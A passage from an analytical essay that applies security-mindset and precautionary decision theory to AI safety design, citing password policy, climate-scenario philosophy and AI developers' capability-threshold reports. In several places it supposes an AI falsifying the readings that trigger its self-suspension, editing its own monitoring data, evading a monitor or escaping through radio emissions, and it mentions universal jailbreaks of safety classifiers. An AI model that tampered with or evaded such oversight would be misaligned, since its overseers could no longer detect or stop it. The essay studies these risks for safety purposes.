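### Why safeguards pile up

Herley's main worry is that the list of measures will keep growing as people accept more such claims. A new attack, or just the idea of one, is a reason to add a measure, and the list can't shrink if no observation can show that an existing measure is unnecessary.

How much this matters depends on how much effort the measures take over time. Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two people agree on a secret key while others listen. If engineers wrongly believed that no other method would do, most of the wasted effort would go into analyzing and building it once. Password rules, by contrast, require repeated effort from users. Design B, the AI that suspends itself until a programmer has checked each new gain, requires both kinds of effort because engineers have to build the measurement once and programmers have to check changes for as long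 as the system keeps improving.

People also can't rank such measures by how much good they do. Herley asks whether it matters more that users don't write down their passwords or that they change them regularly. If the case for each is an untestable claim, users can only ask which set of assumptions sounds more plausible. He cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users was important. Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, mostly agreed with Herley but thought he was too gloomy about ranking measures, because people can still estimate and compare their cost-effectiveness, even if doing so is "more of an art than a science".

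The measures may even be impossible to carry out together. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to keep a breach at one from affecting the others. Suppose someone treats this as necessary for each of 100 accounts and gives each a random 40-bit password, where a bit is the information in one coin toss. The passwords alone take 100 × 40 = 4,000 bits to remember. The user must also remember which of the 100! ways to match passwords to accounts is correct, which adds log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. The total is about 4,525 bits, as much as the first 1,362 digits of π.

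A user who can't do this has to conclude that one of the rules isn't necessary. Herley warns that people often assume instead that whatever is necessary must be possible. People could make the same mistake about AI, since there may be no design that is safe at every capability level. Someone who is sure that safety requires such a design might conclude that researchers will find one if they try hard enough, or that nobody should build advanced AI at all. Either way, they would be basing an important decision on a premise that no observation could refute.

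### Saying when a safeguard should help

A more modest claim is that a safeguard improves security without being necessary. If people who use it suffer fewer break-ins, that supports the claim. But if there is no difference, its defenders can often explain why. Herley gives three such explanations:

- The safeguard is a backup. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks.
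- Attackers currently have an easier way in, and may turn to this one later.
- The attack is rare. If it hits one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of users for several years to see any effect.

All of these may be true. But if defenders accept no result as evidence against a measure, "it improves security" is as unfalsifiable as "it is necessary".

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which the measure should make an observable difference. If the conditions hold and there is still no difference, the claim is false. For lifeboats, the condition is that the ship sinks, so researchers should compare passengers on ships that sank.

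Advocates of design B could say, "If a dangerous gain takes five minutes, an operator will usually miss it and self-suspension will usually stop it." Engineers could test this by adding new abilities to a weak, isolated system at that speed and without warning. If operators stopped the system as often as self-suspension did, the claim would be false.

Engineers could use the same method to test part of the worry about tampering, by giving a weak system permission to edit its own readings and seeing whether it does. This wouldn't show what a much more capable system would do, or whether five-minute gains will ever happen. But it would at least separate the claim that B works under stated conditions from the claim that those conditions will occur.

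### How NIST dropped forced password changes

Herley wrote that no possible observation can justify dropping a security measure. A year later, in 2017, NIST turned against a very common one, the rule that users must change their passwords every few months. Its earlier guidelines had advocated regular resets, according to *NIST’s New Password Rule Book*, an article from ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage information technology. In 2017 NIST wrote that the operators of a login system "SHOULD NOT" require periodic changes, which in its vocabulary discourages a practice without prohibiting it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) say "SHALL NOT", which allows no exceptions. Both editions still require a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

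The best-known evidence came from Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*. Forced changes are supposed to lock out an attacker who has captured a password. The researchers used data from more than 7,700 accounts to study how well an attacker who knew a user's old password could search for the new one. Herley and van Oorschot summarize the result as showing that many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. NIST gives a similar reason in its FAQ. People who know they will soon have to change a password tend to choose a weaker one, and then make a predictable change such as increasing a number.

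The study refuted the rule's assumption that a forced password change shuts the attacker out, but not the claim that regular changes are necessary. Nobody showed that any account will stay safe forever without them, and a defender could still say that users only need to choose their new passwords properly. Herley's proof therefore still holds, but his conclusion that observations can't justify dropping a measure is too strong. People can drop a measure without proving it unnecessary if they learn that it doesn't work or has harmful side effects.

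The part of the rule that NIST kept also fits Herley's remedy, because it includes a condition. A new password should help when someone has stolen the old one.

The reversal was only a partial success. Zhang and colleagues studied how easy passwords were to guess, not how many accounts attackers broke into. Herley and van Oorschot wrote that they knew of no trials showing better outcomes for people who follow various kinds of password advice. NIST's new policy has better reasons behind it than the old one, but not evidence of that kind. The 2025 guidelines also raised the minimum length of a password used on its own from eight characters to 15, so NIST tightened one requirement while removing another.

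Other organizations were slow to change their minds too. The technology news site TechSpot reports that in January 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission was still tweeting advice to change passwords often, but came to agree with Microsoft that frequent changes lead people to choose weaker passwords.

The delay arose partly because one safeguard can make it hard to test another. NIST also withdrew its support for rules that make users include digits and special characters. The computer scientists Robert Morris and Ken Thompson had recommended such characters in the late 1970s, expecting users to choose something close to random strings. They also recommended storing passwords as salted hashes. Herley and van Oorschot point out that hashing made it hard to look at real passwords and check the prediction, and for three decades few people seem to have tried. When researchers finally did, they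 found that the rules did not have the predicted effect.

Design B could keep developers from seeing evidence in the same way. If the system suspends itself whenever its abilities jump, they won't see whether the operator would have been quick enough. To find out, they would have to run separate tests with the automatic check turned off.

### Learning from counterexamples

One breach refutes a claim that a safeguard is sufficient, so developers can learn from the breach and make a better claim. Böhme (2024) bases a method on this in *Guarantees in Security*. He draws on Popper's idea that scientific theories improve when people find observations that contradict them, and on Lakatos's idea that even mathematical theorems improve through counterexamples. He thinks claims about security should develop in the same way.

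In Böhme's method, developers protect software with a technique and then look for an attack that succeeds anyway, for instance by paying outsiders to report flaws. They fix the software and work out why the technique missed the flaw. Then they change the technique to catch the most general version of the problem, and look for another attack.

One of his examples is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof to verify its 8,700 lines of code. A proof published in 2013 showed that seL4 keeps information from leaking between programs that shouldn't share it. Four years later, researchers found Spectre, an attack that exploits the way modern processors save time by predicting which instructions they will need next and starting on them early. Small differences in timing can then reveal secrets. The proof didn't cover timing, which the builder of the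 fortress with the password checker had also overlooked.

Developers now know that a system like seL4 also has to take the same amount of time whatever the secret is. This is a stronger claim than the old one because it can fail in more ways. Böhme still counts seL4 among the most secure systems anyone has built.

Böhme's more general thesis is less testable than his method. He argues that people must assume that exploitable flaws exist in "any sufficiently large software system", and compares security tools to a fishing net that some fish will always slip through. He doesn't say how large is sufficient, so failing to find a flaw in a system can't refute the thesis, because the system may be too small or the flaw may still be undiscovered. His 25 examples each show a way in which assurances can fail, but none could show that every large system has a flaw. He uses the thesis mainly as a reason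 to keep looking for flaws, so people who followed it would only waste some effort if it were false, as with Popper's rule about causes.

The method depends on people surviving the counterexamples. In a 2024 hacking contest, one person broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, and the browsers' makers fixed the flaws. An AI developer could similarly claim that a design is safe up to level 3, try hard to make it fail in isolated tests, and extend the claim to level 4 only after understanding the failures. This works if dangerous flaws show up at levels where the harm is small, but not if the first counterexample is an irreversible catastrophe, because it would then be too late to improve the claim.

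Böhme's loop also has no step for removing a safeguard that was never needed. Developers learn from each successful attack what was missing, but a safeguard that does nothing causes no breach, so it never gets their attention. To find it, somebody has to test the safeguard itself, as Zhang and colleagues did with forced password changes.

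## Which worst cases count and when they should decide

Before engineers can test a safeguard, they have to decide what it should withstand. For an AI system, this means choosing the worst-case range R, and that choice can determine which design they build. In the earlier example with three levels of capability, the dangerous design passed when R stopped at the middle level. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, credits the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson with the general point that when people decide without probabilities, the line they draw between possible and impossible matters as much as the decision rule they pick.

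Anyone who puts a level in R because the system might reach it is claiming that level is possible. Hansson has worked on how to test such claims for new technologies, and Betz has done so for the climate.

### Arguments from mere possibility

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, looked at the debate over nanotechnology, which builds devices on the scale of molecules. Critics feared self-replicating machines that might replace humanity, and enthusiasts hoped for tiny devices that would clear blocked arteries. Nobody knew whether anyone could build either. Both sides used what Hansson calls a mere possibility argument, whose negative version goes like this:

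1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore, nobody should do A.

The argument for the design rule has this form if A is relying on an AI's limits and B is a catastrophe.

Some arguments of this form are good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. If someone warns him that it could be loaded, he should listen, even though nothing suggests that it is. The same form of argument is much weaker as a reason to stop research on devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ because they could prove toxic after years of use. Those devices could also cure people whom existing treatments can't, whereas the visitor gives up nothing by putting the pistol down.

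But anyone can make up any number of these arguments. Almost every action could cause a conflict that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson worries that people will consider only the possibilities somebody happened to mention, or only those that support what they already think. He proposes two tests to prevent this.

The *test of alternative effects* is whether A could also lead to an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and as important. For example, an army could use insect-sized flying robots to attack people, but it could also use them to gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. The prophet who said that dragons attack only cities with defenses was exploiting the lack of such a test. The test applies to design B, which suspends itself after an unapproved gain in ability. A sudden suspension could kill patients if the system runs a hospital's ventilators,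 but not if it answers customers' emails. Designers can therefore judge this objection partly by where people will use the system.

The *test of alternative causes* is to check whether an outcome is just as plausible without its supposed cause. Critics said that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but Hansson points out that any useful new technology might do that. The test helps separate arguments for design B from arguments about AI in general. A system of either design might have harmful goals, so that possibility is no reason to prefer design B to an operator with a pause button. The possibility that the system improves faster than the operator can react is a reason, because only the pause-button design relies on the operator.

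An argument that fails either test no longer counts, but its failure doesn't prove that A is safe. Both tests require only a judgment about whether one possibility is less plausible than another, not a probability.

### Not ruled out, or shown to be possible

Someone still has to decide which possibilities are worth comparing. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, asks how scientists can justify the claim that an outcome is possible, or that it is the worst possible one. Climate scientists can't give reliable probabilities for everything the climate might do, so they often advise governments with a range of scenarios, and they need a method for choosing which scenarios to include.

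An inclusive method keeps every scenario in the range until somebody shows that it conflicts with what people know. Betz calls this *modal falsificationism*, where "modal" means about possibility. A strict method, *modal verificationism*, excludes every scenario until somebody shows that it is consistent with what people know. According to *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, prefers the strict method. The article argues that the strict method is unfit for advising governments and that the inclusive one is sounder, though the article's subtitle mentions the inclusive method's "limitations". In *Varieties of Possibility*, Betz (2009) describes a similar choice as a dilemma and avoids it by distinguishing several kinds of possibility instead of just labeling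 scenarios "possible".

In his terms, to *verify* a possibility is to show that a scenario is consistent with background knowledge, not that it will happen. To *falsify* a possibility is to show that the scenario is false, given that knowledge. Many scenarios are neither verified nor falsified. For instance, some climate scientists think they can rule out the most extreme runaway greenhouse scenarios, but not all the milder ones.

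This makes many claims about what an AI could do testable. One demonstration can verify a possibility. For example, Arbital points out that a program can make a computer's memory chips transmit on cellphone frequencies by reading and writing data in certain patterns, though people used to assume that a computer without a network connection or a radio couldn't transmit anything. A well-supported theory can falsify a possibility, as physics does for an AI that sends signals faster than light. Herley's argument about "can" implies that a failed search for a way out doesn't falsify one.

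Physics also rules out an omnipotent AI, so the Omni Test covers cases that even the inclusive method would leave out. Since these cases can't happen, the test's defenders have to justify including them by claiming that failures there reveal flaws that matter in possible cases.

The philosopher Joel Katzav thinks the inclusive method admits far too many possibilities. His *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* gives the example of a child who worries that the six-year-old next door has hacked an offline Minecraft world and plays in it at night while the computer is switched off. The child knows too little about hacking to rule this out. Katzav objects that there are too many such possibilities to think about, and that decisions based on them may concern things that could never happen. Both objections apply to AI systems much more capable than any that exist.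 The less people know about such systems, the more possibilities the inclusive method puts in R.

But Katzav thinks the strict method, as Betz understands it, demands too much. Nobody can check a prediction against everything people know, and climate models contain simplifications that scientists know to be false. Around 2010, for example, models produced a collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north only when modelers added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. The models were too inaccurate to meet a strict standard for establishing that a collapse was possible this century. Katzav still thinks it is irresponsible to leave a collapse out of an assessment.

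Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, proposes a standard in between. A scenario counts as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of how things basically work in that domain. In practice, someone has to show that something like the actual circumstances and mechanisms could bring it about. In 2016, for example, researchers modeled a mechanism by which Antarctic ice loss could add over a meter to sea level by 2100, though they didn't show that this would happen. Warming could remove the floating ice that holds back glaciers, exposing tall ice cliffs that might collapse and expose more cliffs behind them.

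Katzav's standard would work reasonably well for AI. A gain in ability within ten minutes qualifies, because an operator can connect a system to a new tool or run it on more computers in that time. Testers can investigate whether such a gain could be large enough to do serious harm, which depends on the system and the tool. The claim "It will find some trick that defeats every possible barrier" doesn't qualify until someone describes, at least roughly, how the trick would work.

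This standard leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. The builder of the fortress with the password checker dismissed the timing attack as a "far-flung hypothetical possibility", although researchers demonstrated a timing attack on secure web servers in 2003. Cryptographers deal with unknown attacks by assuming a limit on the attacker's computing time and covering every method within it. AI designers could similarly define R by resources such as time, computing power and access, and not only by a list of scenarios. They would need to identify a mechanism by which the AI could get these resources, but wouldn't have to foresee what it would do with them.

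### Gaps in power between subsystems

Christiano's exchange with Yudkowsky about uneven AI systems was partly a disagreement about which worst cases designers should plan for. On Arbital, Christiano asked whether a design made of many interacting parts has to stay safe even if one part becomes all-knowing and the others don't. He thought this would be a nice property but an ambitious goal, and he wanted evidence that large gaps between the parts were plausible before designers prepared for them.

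Yudkowsky answered that designers should make the AI detect when subsystem A gets too far ahead of subsystem B, and then limit A, suspend the whole system or fail safely in some other way.

This reply describes what to do about a gap without showing that a gap is plausible. It is still a good reply if the detector needs few resources, because a team can then install one without settling how common gaps are. If the detector needs many, or if measuring the parts' abilities is itself a hard research problem, Christiano's question matters again, because a gap has to be more plausible to justify the extra work.

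### How likely the worst case has to be

A simple calculation shows how the two are related. Design A costs 1 to build and does 1,000 units of harm if capability turns out to be high. Design B costs 20 and does no harm at any level. If p is the probability of high capability, the expected losses are

A: 1 + 1,000p

B: 20

B is better when 1 + 1,000p > 20, which means when p is more than 0.019, or 1.9 percent.

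Someone who is 95 percent sure that capability will stay low should still choose B, because the remaining 5 percent gives A an expected loss of 51. To recommend B, a defender of the design rule needs only a lower bound on p, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast that capability will very probably be high. But the lower bound is still a claim about the world, and a critic who puts p at 1 percent can reasonably reject it, since A's expected loss is then only 11.

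The general condition is the same as for fixing an exotic software bug. If B costs K more than A and prevents harm H, B is better when

p > K/H

If B costs 900 instead of 20, K is 899 and p has to be above 89.9 percent to justify B. That is nearly the forecast that the design rule was supposed to avoid. A strict worst-case rule would still recommend B, because 900 is less than the 1,001 that A could lose. Putting high capability in R therefore amounts to acting as if p were above K/H, whatever K is.

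At the other extreme, B might require no more resources than A. B is then at least as good whatever happens, so choosing it doesn't require a probability estimate. Storing hashed passwords comes close to this, since hashing takes little extra work. Many persuasive examples of the security mindset are similar, which may be why people who accept them can still disagree about AI.

If the harm is enormous, K/H becomes tiny. With K at 19 and H at a billion, a probability of one in 50 million is enough to justify B, so almost any disaster someone can imagine might seem to justify it. In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Hopster (2021) argues that greater harm lowers the amount of evidence needed for precautions, but only once there is enough evidence to treat the threat as realistic. His example is the fear that 5G telephone networks damage people's health.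 The imagined harm is very large, but he sees no credible scientific basis for it, so it justifies no precautions.

Hopster admits that the boundary of "realistic" may be vague, though some cases clearly fall on either side. That vagueness could let "sufficiently realistic" protect a worst-case rule from criticism, just as "sufficiently intelligent" protects a threshold claim. Katzav requires a mechanism, which makes that harder.

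B may also cause a disaster that A would avoid. If that disaster has probability s and does the same harm H, B is better only when p − s > K/H. This is a numerical version of Hansson's test of alternative effects. When H is enormous, the choice depends almost entirely on whether p is greater than s, so a large harm alone doesn't determine which option is better.

Some people try to avoid estimating p by treating every outcome as equally likely. The philosopher Greg Bognar argued that doing this and then minimizing expected loss makes a separate precautionary rule unnecessary, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. But the answer then depends on how people divide up the outcomes, even when they have learned nothing new about AI. If the two outcomes are "low" and "high", p is 50 percent and B has a much lower expected loss. If there are 100 levels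 of capability and only the top one is dangerous, p is 1 percent and A has the lower expected loss.

In *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, Dethier (2023) objects to giving up probabilities altogether, partly because a bare list of possibilities can't correct for known biases in the models. Katzav replies that probabilities based on those models are unreliable by an amount nobody can measure. A lower bound on p is a useful compromise because it requires less knowledge than an exact probability, and people can argue about whether 1.9 percent is too high without agreeing on a best estimate.

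### A safeguard that might not work

So far B has always worked. Suppose instead that it might fail completely at high capability, because the system falsifies the readings that should trigger a suspension. The possible losses are now as follows:

| | Capability stays low | Capability is high and B works | Capability is high and B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Design B | 20 | 20 | 1,020 |

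*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A's worst outcome is 1,001 and B's is 1,020, so a team that follows maximin chooses A and rejects the safeguard, even though people associate the rule with caution. This happens because the worst outcome of all is paying for the safeguard and having the disaster anyway.

Another rule, *minimax regret*, leads to the opposite choice. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have. The largest possible regret is 981 for A and 19 for B, so B is the better choice under this rule.

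Hansson used a similar case about a dying lake, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Adding iron acetate might or might not save the lake, but it would harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as 12 units of harm and the effect on the animals as 5, maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is then 12 units of harm, compared with 17 if the treatment fails. Minimax regret favors treating it, since the greatest possible regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without. Hansson thought that leaving the lake alone was the precautionary choice, whereas Chisholm and Clarke preferred minimax regret, partly because it can recommend precautions that may not work.

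For the two AI designs, minimax regret seems more sensible, because B adds only 19 to a possible loss of 1,001. If B fails with probability r when capability is high, B has the lower expected loss when p(1 − r) > 0.019. That requires p to be above 3.8 percent if r is 50 percent, and above 19 percent if r is 90 percent. "Plan for the worst" is therefore an incomplete instruction even when everyone agrees on R. Designers also need evidence about how well the safeguard would work.

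### What caution takes from other work

Christiano's second objection, in a comment on Arbital, is that people who tell others to adopt the security mindset are often implicitly claiming that preventing attacks is worth the extra work. He thought the usual comparison between extra work and failure was misleading for AI, because researchers were choosing between "failing because of X" and "failing because of Y."

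Christiano used X for problems that he thought very likely to rule out a method of controlling AI, for example because it would make a system 100 times as expensive to run or would work only if AI develops in an unlikely way. He used Y for problems that look troubling mainly to someone with the security mindset. He worked mostly on X and thought MIRI's researchers were more interested in Y. To justify prioritizing Y, they would have to show that projects were doomed unless someone solved it, or that it was much more likely than X or easier to fix. He felt that nobody had shown this yet, and that the attempts mostly relied on claims about very fast AI progress that he found implausible.

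The lower bound of 1.9 percent is not enough to answer him. Suppose X has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster and Y independently has a 3 percent chance, and that preventing either adds 19 to the cost. Each fix is worth making. But if the team can make only one, fixing X leaves a 3 percent chance of disaster, while fixing Y leaves a 30 percent chance. Anyone who defends working on Y therefore has to compare it with working on X, not just with doing nothing.

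Yudkowsky's own estimate of the extra work is high. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to his dialogue between Coral and Amber, Coral says that making a novel system robust adds at least two years or 50 percent to its development time, whichever is less, and calls this a very optimistic lower bound. The robust system also does less. In her view, OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the more popular operating system Ubuntu does, because its developers can't review that much code as carefully.

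The delay can also defeat its purpose. Amber has invested in a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries, and its founder worries that a competitor will reach the market first. Coral warns that any fast way to build something carefully can be made even faster by dropping the care. If a careless competitor wins, customers get insecure drones anyway, and the careful company's extra work protects nobody. The chance that someone else builds A before B is ready should therefore count against B.

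Christiano wanted to begin with relatively unconservative research and adopt the security mindset once people understood which approaches might work. He guessed that a similar order would have suited early cryptography, when researchers first had to find ideas for making secure communication practical. Coral insists that nobody can add robustness to software as an afterthought. Both could be right, because Christiano was talking about the order of research and Coral about building a product. A team can explore a fragile idea and still refuse to release a system based on it. The plan becomes risky if companies start to build on the fragile idea before researchers have applied the security mindset to it.

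### When every option fails

The design rule sets an absolute limit, a, on the worst-case loss, so every design can fail, just as a list of security requirements can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a is 30. Design A can lose 1,001, and a weaker version of B, which only halves the harm, can lose 520, so both fail.

The team could build nothing, but that also has consequences. Arbital says of trying to outwit a hostile superintelligence that "the winning move is not to play", and some people go further and call for a halt to development. If not building would deprive people of benefits worth 50, it too exceeds the limit of 30, and the rule leaves the team with no permissible choice. The team can avoid this by exempting inaction from the limit, but then it has assumed that inaction is acceptable instead of showing it.

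The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to strong precautionary principles in general. If governments must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, no matter how speculative the evidence is, they must also avoid regulations that pose such risks. Almost any regulation poses some risk of this kind, and so does not regulating, so the principle rules out both.

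Defenders answer that most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, case studies of hazards where regulators disregarded early warnings support the claim that the dangers are rarely equal. This is a fair answer to Sunstein's version, but it requires someone to compare the dangers. For AI, delay might leave diseases uncured or give a careless developer time to catch up. Those harms could be severe, though human extinction would be worse and irreversible.

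Maximin avoids the deadlock because it compares the options, so at least one is always best or tied for best. Suppose the team's three options have worst-case losses of 1,001, 520 for the weaker version of B, and 50 for building nothing. Under maximin, the team should build nothing. But if another developer would respond by building design A, the worst-case loss from building nothing is at least 1,000, and the team should build the weaker version of B. The choice then depends on a forecast of what other people will do, or at least on whether their building A belongs in the range.

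### Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5. Following maximin means choosing the first, even if the second is 99 percent certain to pay 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that people should let the worst case decide only under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

1. People can't know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
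2. They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Gardiner thinks the everyday decision to buy insurance meets these conditions, and that disputes about climate policy are mostly about whether the conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies that no single principle covers even the central cases, and that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation work better when used together. Even if that is right, Gardiner's list is useful for finding where people disagree about AI.

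The first condition holds fairly well for systems far more capable than existing ones. People offer probabilities, but their estimates differ widely and are based on little comparable experience. The condition doesn't hold for everything in R. If testers can measure how often a current system gets around its monitor, the team should use that measurement. If everyone agrees that p is well above or well below 1.9 percent, the team can use the calculation to choose between A and B without maximin.

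Whether the second condition holds depends on what people would give up. A company that has to pay 20 instead of 1 for a safer design loses little. A decision to build no advanced AI could mean giving up cures and a great deal of wealth, which many people care about very much. Others think no gain could compensate for a risk of extinction, and would say the condition holds even then. This disagreement is about values, so better forecasts wouldn't resolve it.

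Extinction clearly satisfies the third condition. But the cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable outcome, and researchers don't know how to create a design that guarantees one at every level of capability. They have a better chance with a bounded range. For example, Design B might have an acceptable worst case up to level 8 if engineers can show that systems up to that level can't defeat its measurements.

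The fourth condition excludes the Omni Test's omnipotent AI, but not a system that gets out through a radio signal or gains a dangerous ability before an operator can react, if someone can describe how that would happen. The AI case therefore meets Gardiner's conditions for some decisions, mainly those where the danger has a plausible mechanism and designers can replace a specific assumption about the AI's limits without giving up much, but not for a general rule that every design must be safe at every level. For the decisions in between, designers need evidence about p, and the most direct evidence is how often people have wrongly assumed that AI systems couldn't do something.

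## How long assumptions about AI's limits have lasted

One of the four facts behind the design rule is that designers can't reliably put a limit on what a system will be able to do. A more specific version is that safety arguments that assume such a limit stop holding sooner than their authors expect, and people can check this against the record.

An argument that assumes a limit on AI expires when its authors can no longer support the assumption, even if nobody has shown that it is false. The claim is that this tends to happen sooner than its authors expected. An assumption that lasts three months supports the claim if its authors expected it to last two years, but counts against the claim if they expected one month. If most assumptions last at least as long as their authors expected, the claim is false.

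AI companies' safety documents are a good place to look for cases, because the companies date them and describe what they measured.

### Help with biological weapons

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds for its models. One is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic scientific education who want to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model needs stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), unless the company has shown that the model is well below this threshold.

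In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 protections because it judged the model "sufficiently far below" the threshold for the stricter ASL-3. That assumption about limits didn't hold for the company's next major model, Claude Opus 4, which it released under ASL-3 in May. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why. Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tasks that testers use as proxies for weapons work, and some outside experts reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic kept the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

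Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it had not confirmed that the model had done so. It said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. So Anthropic stopped relying on the assumption after three months, though it may still have been true.

The limit also did not expire sooner than Anthropic expected. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it warned that future models might soon reach the threshold, and it began preparing the stricter protections before it knew whether the next model would need them. This case shows that a limit can be short-lived and that a developer can anticipate this.

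The new safety argument also relies on assumptions about limits, this time on what people can do. Under ASL-3, separate AI models called classifiers check Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block dangerous biological information. Anthropic also uses more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. The argument assumes that users will find it very hard to discover a "universal jailbreak", a way of writing prompts that reliably defeats the safeguards, and that the thieves won't be a government. Outside testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic says it found ways to fix them.

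OpenAI took a similar step on July 17, 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company decided to treat the model as having "High" biological capability, meaning it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and the test results were mixed. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, the agent got four right, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But it did no better than earlier models on virology questions, and it scored below the typical PhD scientist at correcting faulty laboratory procedures.

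OpenAI explained that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold and that several small gains could together put a model over it. Design B would have the same problem if it compared each version only with the one before. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 the following month, still without definitive evidence.

### Turning software flaws into attacks

The shortest-lived limit in these documents concerns hacking. In March 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 a list of flaws the model had helped find in the Firefox browser and asked it to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred tests, which cost about $4,000 in total. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which was good news for defenders, who mainly need to find flaws to fix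 them.

Anthropic expected this limit to be temporary too, writing that the gap was unlikely to "last very long", according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Discovers 22 Firefox Vulnerabilities in Two Weeks*. The article also reports that the two exploits worked only in a test environment with some security features turned off.

The gap lasted about a month. On April 7, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported repeating the experiment with a new model, which produced 181 working exploits (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). They hadn't trained it specifically to do this, and they attribute the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer that monitors only the abilities it is trying to improve could therefore miss the one that invalidates its safety argument. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available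 and instead gave access to selected organizations, so that they could fix their software before other people had a similar model.

Some skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. This is close to a direct measurement of how much earlier than expected a limit stopped holding. A company that had extended the trend line in early 2026 would have expected a model this capable in about November, and would have planned on having about seven more months than it did.

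Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at *finding* flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organizations reported 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, so the organizations may have found more because they looked harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

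A limit can also stop holding without a new model. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that more computing power at the time of use can greatly improve a model's hacking, and noted that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". A developer who tests a model only once, before release, may therefore be relying on a limit that users can remove by spending more on computing power.

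### Forecasts of AI progress

None of these companies published how long it expected a limit to last. Forecasters do publish dates, so their record is better evidence about whether people expect limits to last too long. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

Most people underestimated how fast AI would improve. On FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, Todd had predicted that the best AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. Most members of a forecasting panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI could succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take people three hours, but AI reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would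 solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects were more accurate. Todd and most others had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and progress has been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had considered extreme.

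These results support the claim about limits, but many of the forecasts are medians, which reality should exceed about half the time even if the forecasters are good. A safety argument should rest on a much more cautious number. Someone who thinks a model will probably score 32 percent might still see a 10 percent chance of 60 percent or more, and a designer should plan for the 60. It would take a record of outcomes beyond the levels that forecasters had considered very unlikely to show that people can't set limits. Todd's formal forecasts included ranges. Three of the five outcomes fell inside them, and the other two came earlier. These two misses are only weak evidence for the claim, because if misses were equally likely in both directions, both would fall on the same side half the time.

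The other reservation is that the forecasts didn't fail independently. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so many of the forecasts were a compromise between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, so the forecasts for mathematics and coding were both too low. Counting them as separate failures would overstate the evidence.

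### Limits that have held so far

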